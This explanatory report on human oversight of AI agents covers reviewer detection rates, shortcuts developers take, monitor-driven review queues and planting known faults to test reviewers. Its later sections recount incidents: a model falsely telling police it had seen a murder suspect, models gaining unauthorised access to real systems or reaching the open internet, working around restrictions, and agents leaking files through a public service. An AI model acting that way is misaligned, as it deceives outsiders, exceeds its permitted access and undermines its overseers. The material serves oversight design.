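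Suppose the desk has two equally common kinds of fault, which a reviewer finds 75% and 8% of the time. One reviewer finds 41.5% of all faults. Two independent reviewers find 94% of the first kind and 15% of the second, or 55% overall. If a reviewer had the same 41.5% chance of finding every fault, two would find 66%.

The second reading also takes time away from other runs. If the two people read different runs instead, they cover twice as many and find about 50% more faults in total, provided the additional runs are equally likely to be harmful. A desk that can read ten of its 66 flagged runs should therefore normally have one person read each. A few double readings are still worthwhile to measure how much reviewers disagree.

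### Rare faults

Two-thirds of the agent's solutions in that experiment were faulty, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. At the refund desk, only one run in a hundred is harmful, and evidence suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

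Later experiments gave conflicting evidence about the reason. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found the same effect, but it disappeared when volunteers could take back their previous answer. Many of the misses may have been hasty keypresses by people used to answering no. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe offered the same option with images that looked more like real baggage X-rays, and volunteers still missed many rare targets.

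A study of radiologists comes closest to an operator's situation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

All these tasks involve images, so the effect may not carry over to reading traces. A reviewer of the kettle run has to compare two statements made at different times, which is not much like spotting a shape. If the effect does carry over, a monitor also helps reviewers miss less, because it raises the harmful share of what they read from 1% to about 11%. In the 2005 experiment, a similar increase nearly halved the misses.

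### How developers review agents' work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about the agents they used at work. The developers restricted agents in advance, planned tasks with them, sometimes watched them work, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched closely. Most gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the output.

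Reviewing that output was hard because there was so much of it and they hadn't written it themselves. Every correction also meant another full review, since the agent might have changed something else along the way. The developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
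- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

The first shortcut would fail in the kettle run, where the manager planned to refund the item the customer was returning but then refunded a different one. The second fails on the kind of silent defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. A match gives some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with nine judges.

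One developer read and approved every line of code that other teams would depend on, and several were content to let agents run freely on prototypes. Reviewing high-stakes code more closely seems a sensible way to divide limited attention, as long as the developer judges the stakes correctly.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and all regularly used agents. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users take, but not how often they miss faults as a result.

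### People reading multi-agent traces

These developers mostly reviewed code, and the 36 programmers each worked with one agent. No experiment appears to measure how often people find harm in multi-agent traces when most are harmless. No one seems to have measured how that rate changes over a shift, or how often reviewers raise false alarms on such traces.

The labelling of Who&When comes closest to such a test, but the experts knew that every run had failed, and their task was to find the cause.

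Some evidence suggests that traces often contain what a careful reader would need to catch a mistake before the run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure occurred. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The kettle run fits this pattern, because the customer's request for the coat was in the trace all along. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, so the percentages depend on how well it read the traces. They also don't show that a person would have noticed the evidence.

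A text search of the raw logs showed that in 26 of the 58 long runs in Who&When, the model supplier's content filter had stopped the manager, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the manager. They weren't necessarily wrong, since that agent may well have made the decisive mistake earlier. But the labels have no category for a failure of the software around the agents, so an operator who relied on them would not learn that the filter was ending so many runs.

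Trace length also limits human review. The researchers dropped seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because neither a person nor a model could read them in one pass. Reading 200,000 characters of English takes more than two hours at a normal speed, and a reviewer has to remember what one agent claimed at the start to notice that another contradicts it at the end.

### How far deployed agents run on their own

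Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, collected survey responses on 86 agent systems in use or on trial and interviewed 20 development teams. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluated their systems, 74% used human checks.

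Ten steps are few enough to read in full. Many of these systems also had time for a person to approve an action, since 66% could take minutes or longer to respond. However, a person who intervenes may just be answering the agent's question or giving it the next task, rather than auditing it. Most respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events, and the survey ended in October 2025, so its figures may not describe the longer-running agents that companies use now.

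The interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response and passed the ones it was unsure about to experts. People also checked a random sample of the responses that the judge was confident about, but the study doesn't report how large these samples were.

Two systems that perform almost equally well without human review can need considerably different amounts of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark called READY, in which the accuracy of two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 runs a day, that is 392 reviews for one system and 296 for the other, both far more than the ten complete runs that the refund desk can read.

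In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) name oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way agent systems can fail. An operator can work out in advance whether this will happen. If the gated monitor flags 66 runs a day and people read ten, the backlog grows by 56 a day and reaches 280 after a five-day week. The operator must either pay for more reading or decide which flags nobody will read. Making that decision deliberately is safer than leaving it to whichever reviewer is working through the queue.

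### Testing reviewers with known failures

An operator can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by adding traces with known faults to their queue without telling them which ones. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the desk's reviewers find eight of 20 planted faults, a detection rate of 40% with a 95% Wilson interval of 22% to 61%. The operator can use this rate to correct an estimate of harm. If the reviewers also found three harmful runs among 300 chosen at random, the uncorrected rate of harm is 1%. The corrected estimate is 3/0.4 = 7.5 harmful runs, or 2.5%. Using the two ends of the interval gives between 5 and 14 harmful runs. The full uncertainty is larger, because this range leaves out the sampling error in the three finds.

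The test takes up reading time and can change the behaviour it measures. If reviewers read ten random runs a day, planting one fault a day uses a tenth of their capacity, and 20 faults take about a month of working days. The daily fault also raises the share of harmful runs from 1% to about 11%. Reviewers who see a harmful run every day may well be more alert than those who see one every two weeks, so the test would make them look better than they are. To keep the share near 2%, the operator could plant only one fault per 100 runs, and 20 faults would then take 200 working days.

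Flagged runs are easier to use for this purpose because about 11% of them are already harmful. Planting one fault every five days would raise that share only to about 13%, and the operator would have 20 results after 100 working days. These results would measure how well people review flagged runs, but would give little evidence of how well they would review random runs, where harm is much rarer.

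The planted faults should resemble real ones as much as possible. CatchBench found that edited traces can contain a regular pattern that reveals the edits, so copies of past incidents are a better source than invented errors. The operator should plant faults only in stored traces, where they can't affect a customer. The test should also include unusual but harmless runs, since otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

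Reviewers should also see their results afterwards. Participants in the programming experiment did better after feedback, but their confidence did not become more accurate. The experiment had no group without feedback, so an operator can't yet say how much improvement to expect from it.

### A false police tip found after 72 days

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area. It was working alone on a test that *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes as generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

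Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and only then stopped the automated process that had led to it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published a report two days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Because 72 of the 81 days before the police were told had passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, faster reporting alone would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

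The tip never reached the investigators because it was marked as spam. The police did not explain why. A filter at the receiving end therefore limited the damage, and Anthropic did not control that filter and could not have counted on it.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. An auditor who checked the trace only against this list might have approved it. To see the problem, the auditor had to ask whether the statement in the form was true. The model was trying out web pages and could not have witnessed anything in Philadelphia.

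A check before the tool call could have held the form until someone had read it. When a process tries out random web pages, many of the forms may be harmless searches, so holding every one could create a long queue. A narrower rule might hold only forms that send a message to an outside organisation. That rule could also have caught another incident in Anthropic's report, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

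Anthropic says most of the incidents in the report involved what it calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Looking only for that pattern could miss cases like the false tip, where no restriction on forms blocked the model.

### What a review of old transcripts covers

While the false tip was still undiscovered, Anthropic was searching transcripts of cybersecurity tests for other problems. On 30 July, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. However thorough, that review could not have found the tip, which came from a different kind of test.

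A broader search can cover too many transcripts for people to read. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports on a search for models that had reached the open internet. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would occupy about 4,000 people for a year. An automatic scan with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would flag 1.9 million harmless transcripts, and keeping false alarms below 500 would require a rate of about one in a million. That rate is plausible for a very specific question, such as whether a model contacted an address outside its test environment, but much harder to achieve for a vague one, such as whether the model did anything it shouldn't have.

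According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has also added a classifier that checks during the run for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay for the kinds of incident it covers. It would probably not have stopped the false tip, because visiting websites was part of the task.

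OpenAI has also had delays, though shorter ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on six incidents the company disclosed, gives dates for two. OpenAI found one after ten days and the other after 22. Such figures leave out incidents that nobody has found, so they make detection look faster than it is.

One of the six involved several agents working together on a spreadsheet. They couldn't open each other's local files, so they shared the workbook by uploading it to a public service. A reviewer who read only one agent's trace would have seen that agent share a file with another agent or download one. To recognise the leak, the reviewer had to know that anyone might be able to reach the service. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a faulty file set-up, which it has fixed, and its monitoring now gives this kind of incident the highest priority.
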